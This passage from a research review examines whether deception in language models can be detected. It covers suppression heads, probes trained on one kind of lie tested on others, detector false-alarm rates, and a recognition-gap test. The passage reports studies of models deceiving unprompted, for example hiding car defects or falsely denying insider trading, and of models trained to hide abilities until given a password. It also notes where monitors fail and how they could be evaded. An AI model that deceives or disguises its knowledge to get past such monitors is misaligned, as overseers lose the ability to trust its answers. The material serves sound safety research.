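Even that admission is uncertain evidence of what caused the first answer, because the model produced it after reading a new question. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as proof that the reason already existed. For example, a model that says it has secretly chosen a number may settle on one only when asked to reveal it.

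A model can also reason honestly without mentioning a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes cases where the hint changes the written argument. In one, the argument reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. A reader can follow that argument and reject it, but doesn't learn that the hint prompted it.

### Could suppressing parts serve as a lie detector?

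If researchers can find the heads that push a withheld word down, a monitor could watch those heads to detect when a model is hiding something, but only if different kinds of withholding use the same heads. Those heads would also have to be active only when the model withholds something, and their activity would have to look different from ordinary calibration.

The best evidence for shared parts comes from Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*. They built five situations in which a model benefits from deceiving but isn't told to, including a card game and a used-car sale in which the seller knows about defects. They cut off four models' reasoning after particular sentences and sampled 50 continuations from each point to measure how often the model went on to deceive. In some traces, a single sentence sharply raised that rate. In every model, patching a selected set of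 fewer than 10% of the attention heads made such commitments to deception less likely. Heads selected in one situation also had this effect when patched in the others.

If concealing a broken gearbox and bluffing at cards depend on some of the same attention heads, a general monitor for deception may be possible. But the heads that affect a decision to deceive may not be the ones that lower a word's score. The labels are also imperfect, since the maze game counts any move off the shortest path as deceptive, even when the guide has made an honest mistake.

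Studies disagree on whether a probe trained on one kind of deception can detect others. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on role-played lies detects lies in a bluffing game, even in a different model family, although its controls for length gave mixed results. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap across ten datasets. The best single probe scored an average AUC of 0.721, where 0.5 is chance. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results.

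*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that a prompt requests with lies that it only rewards, using Llama-3.1-70B. The two had partly similar directions in the model's activations, with cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. But when probes trained on requested lies were used to tell the types apart, they correctly labelled only 39% of spontaneous omissions and 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Word bans are also requests, so a detector built from them could miss concealment that nobody requested.

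Luikham's results also suggest that a place where researchers can control a behaviour may be a poor place to detect it. Vectors taken from the last token of the prompt were the best at making the model more or less deceptive, but a probe at that token was right only 53% of the time on spontaneous deception, barely better than guessing.

Different ways of avoiding an answer can also use different parts of the network. Zhou and colleagues found that negation works mostly by building an alternative and less by suppression. In Gemma, Yoon and colleagues undid the effect of "not" on what one attention head reads from the answer's tokens, which made the original answer more likely by 0.129 nats on average. In one example, the model replaced "Red" with "Blue" even though this head had been promoting words related to black, so a head that makes an answer less likely need not determine its replacement.

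### False alarms from ordinary text

Attention heads that suppress words are often active when a model isn't concealing anything. In the Pythia models that Dahiya and Blondin studied, the heads that suppress a repeated name do so in ordinary sentences about people giving each other things. A monitor that tracked GPT-2's L10H7 would report "love" as a withheld answer in "All's fair in love and war". Chat models can also avoid words for harmless reasons, such as a word game or a request not to spoil a film's ending.

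A monitor can be useful even if the parts of the network it reads are also active when nothing is being concealed, provided that false alarms are rare enough. The detectors tested in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) fall well short of that. The paper compared six detectors on four models, with each set to flag 1% of a dataset's honest answers, and the best result on any model was 47% of lies caught. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, a detector with those rates would raise about 21 false alarms for every lie it caught.

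They also found that some directions meant to detect deception mostly respond to wording. In nearly every lie in one of their datasets, the model claims not to know a hazardous fact. 78 of Llama-3.3-70B's lies and 112 of its honest replies are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these identical replies, directions built from deceptive and honest role-play separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions could. A direction built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer separated them on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

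Telling suppression from calibration is harder still without a second prompt. Wang and colleagues compared two prompts, but a monitor has only one and may not have a specific word to check. Heads that reduce overconfidence also make likely words less likely, so a low contribution to "California" on its own doesn't show which is happening.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* reports that, on average, models attended to a concept barely more when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt forbade something else, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.55). Several heads, however, attended much more to a concept when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt asked for it. A monitor might use those heads if they turned out to suppress the concept rather than copy it.

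The best argument that suppression can be recognised is that it cuts the odds a thousandfold, a much larger change than GPT-2's calibrating heads make. Researchers could test a monitor by subtracting the suppressing heads' contributions from a single run and checking whether the top answer changes. They would need to count how often it changes in ordinary conversation, including cases like "love" and "war".

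### Comparing what a model recognises with what it says

A detector can skip the suppressing parts and look for a gap between the model's knowledge and its answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique that presents a suspect with the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and used known questions to find a direction $w$ that separates correct options from wrong ones. Each option $j$ then gets a recognition score $r_j$, the projection of its vector onto $w$. The detector computes

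$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat{y}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the option that the model chose. If "California" scores 2.0 and the model answers "Nevada", which scores 0.5, then $D$ is 1.5. A model that has no idea where the bridge is should have similar scores for every option, and so a small $D$.

When eight models were prompted to answer wrongly, the highest-scoring option was the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer. The method also worked on models trained to hide abilities until they receive a password. It needs a list of candidate answers, and the full detector needs a copy of the model from before the change. Dingeto warns that training a model to disguise its recognition can defeat the method.

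Comparing what a model knows with what it outputs seems a more direct way to detect withheld answers than watching suppressor heads, because it doesn't depend on how the model avoids the answer. But it would flag a model that says "Nevada" because it was told to, or one that is playing a role, just as readily as one that is lying, since a gap between knowledge and output shows that the model withheld something, not that it was trying to mislead anyone.

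Shkolnikov illustrates this with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, though nothing in it favours deception. To show deceit, researchers would need evidence that the advantage of misleading someone affects the choice. They could compare how strongly a model favours a false denial after trading, which protects its gains, with how strongly it favours a false confession when it hasn't traded, which gains it nothing. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism, while in other tests changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a false answer.

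Researchers could run a similar test with the bridge prompt by keeping the ban on "California" and varying only whether the prompt says the reader knows about the ban. If "Nevada" is equally likely in both cases, the model is probably just following the instruction. If "Nevada" is more likely when the reader doesn't know, the chance to mislead them is affecting the answer.
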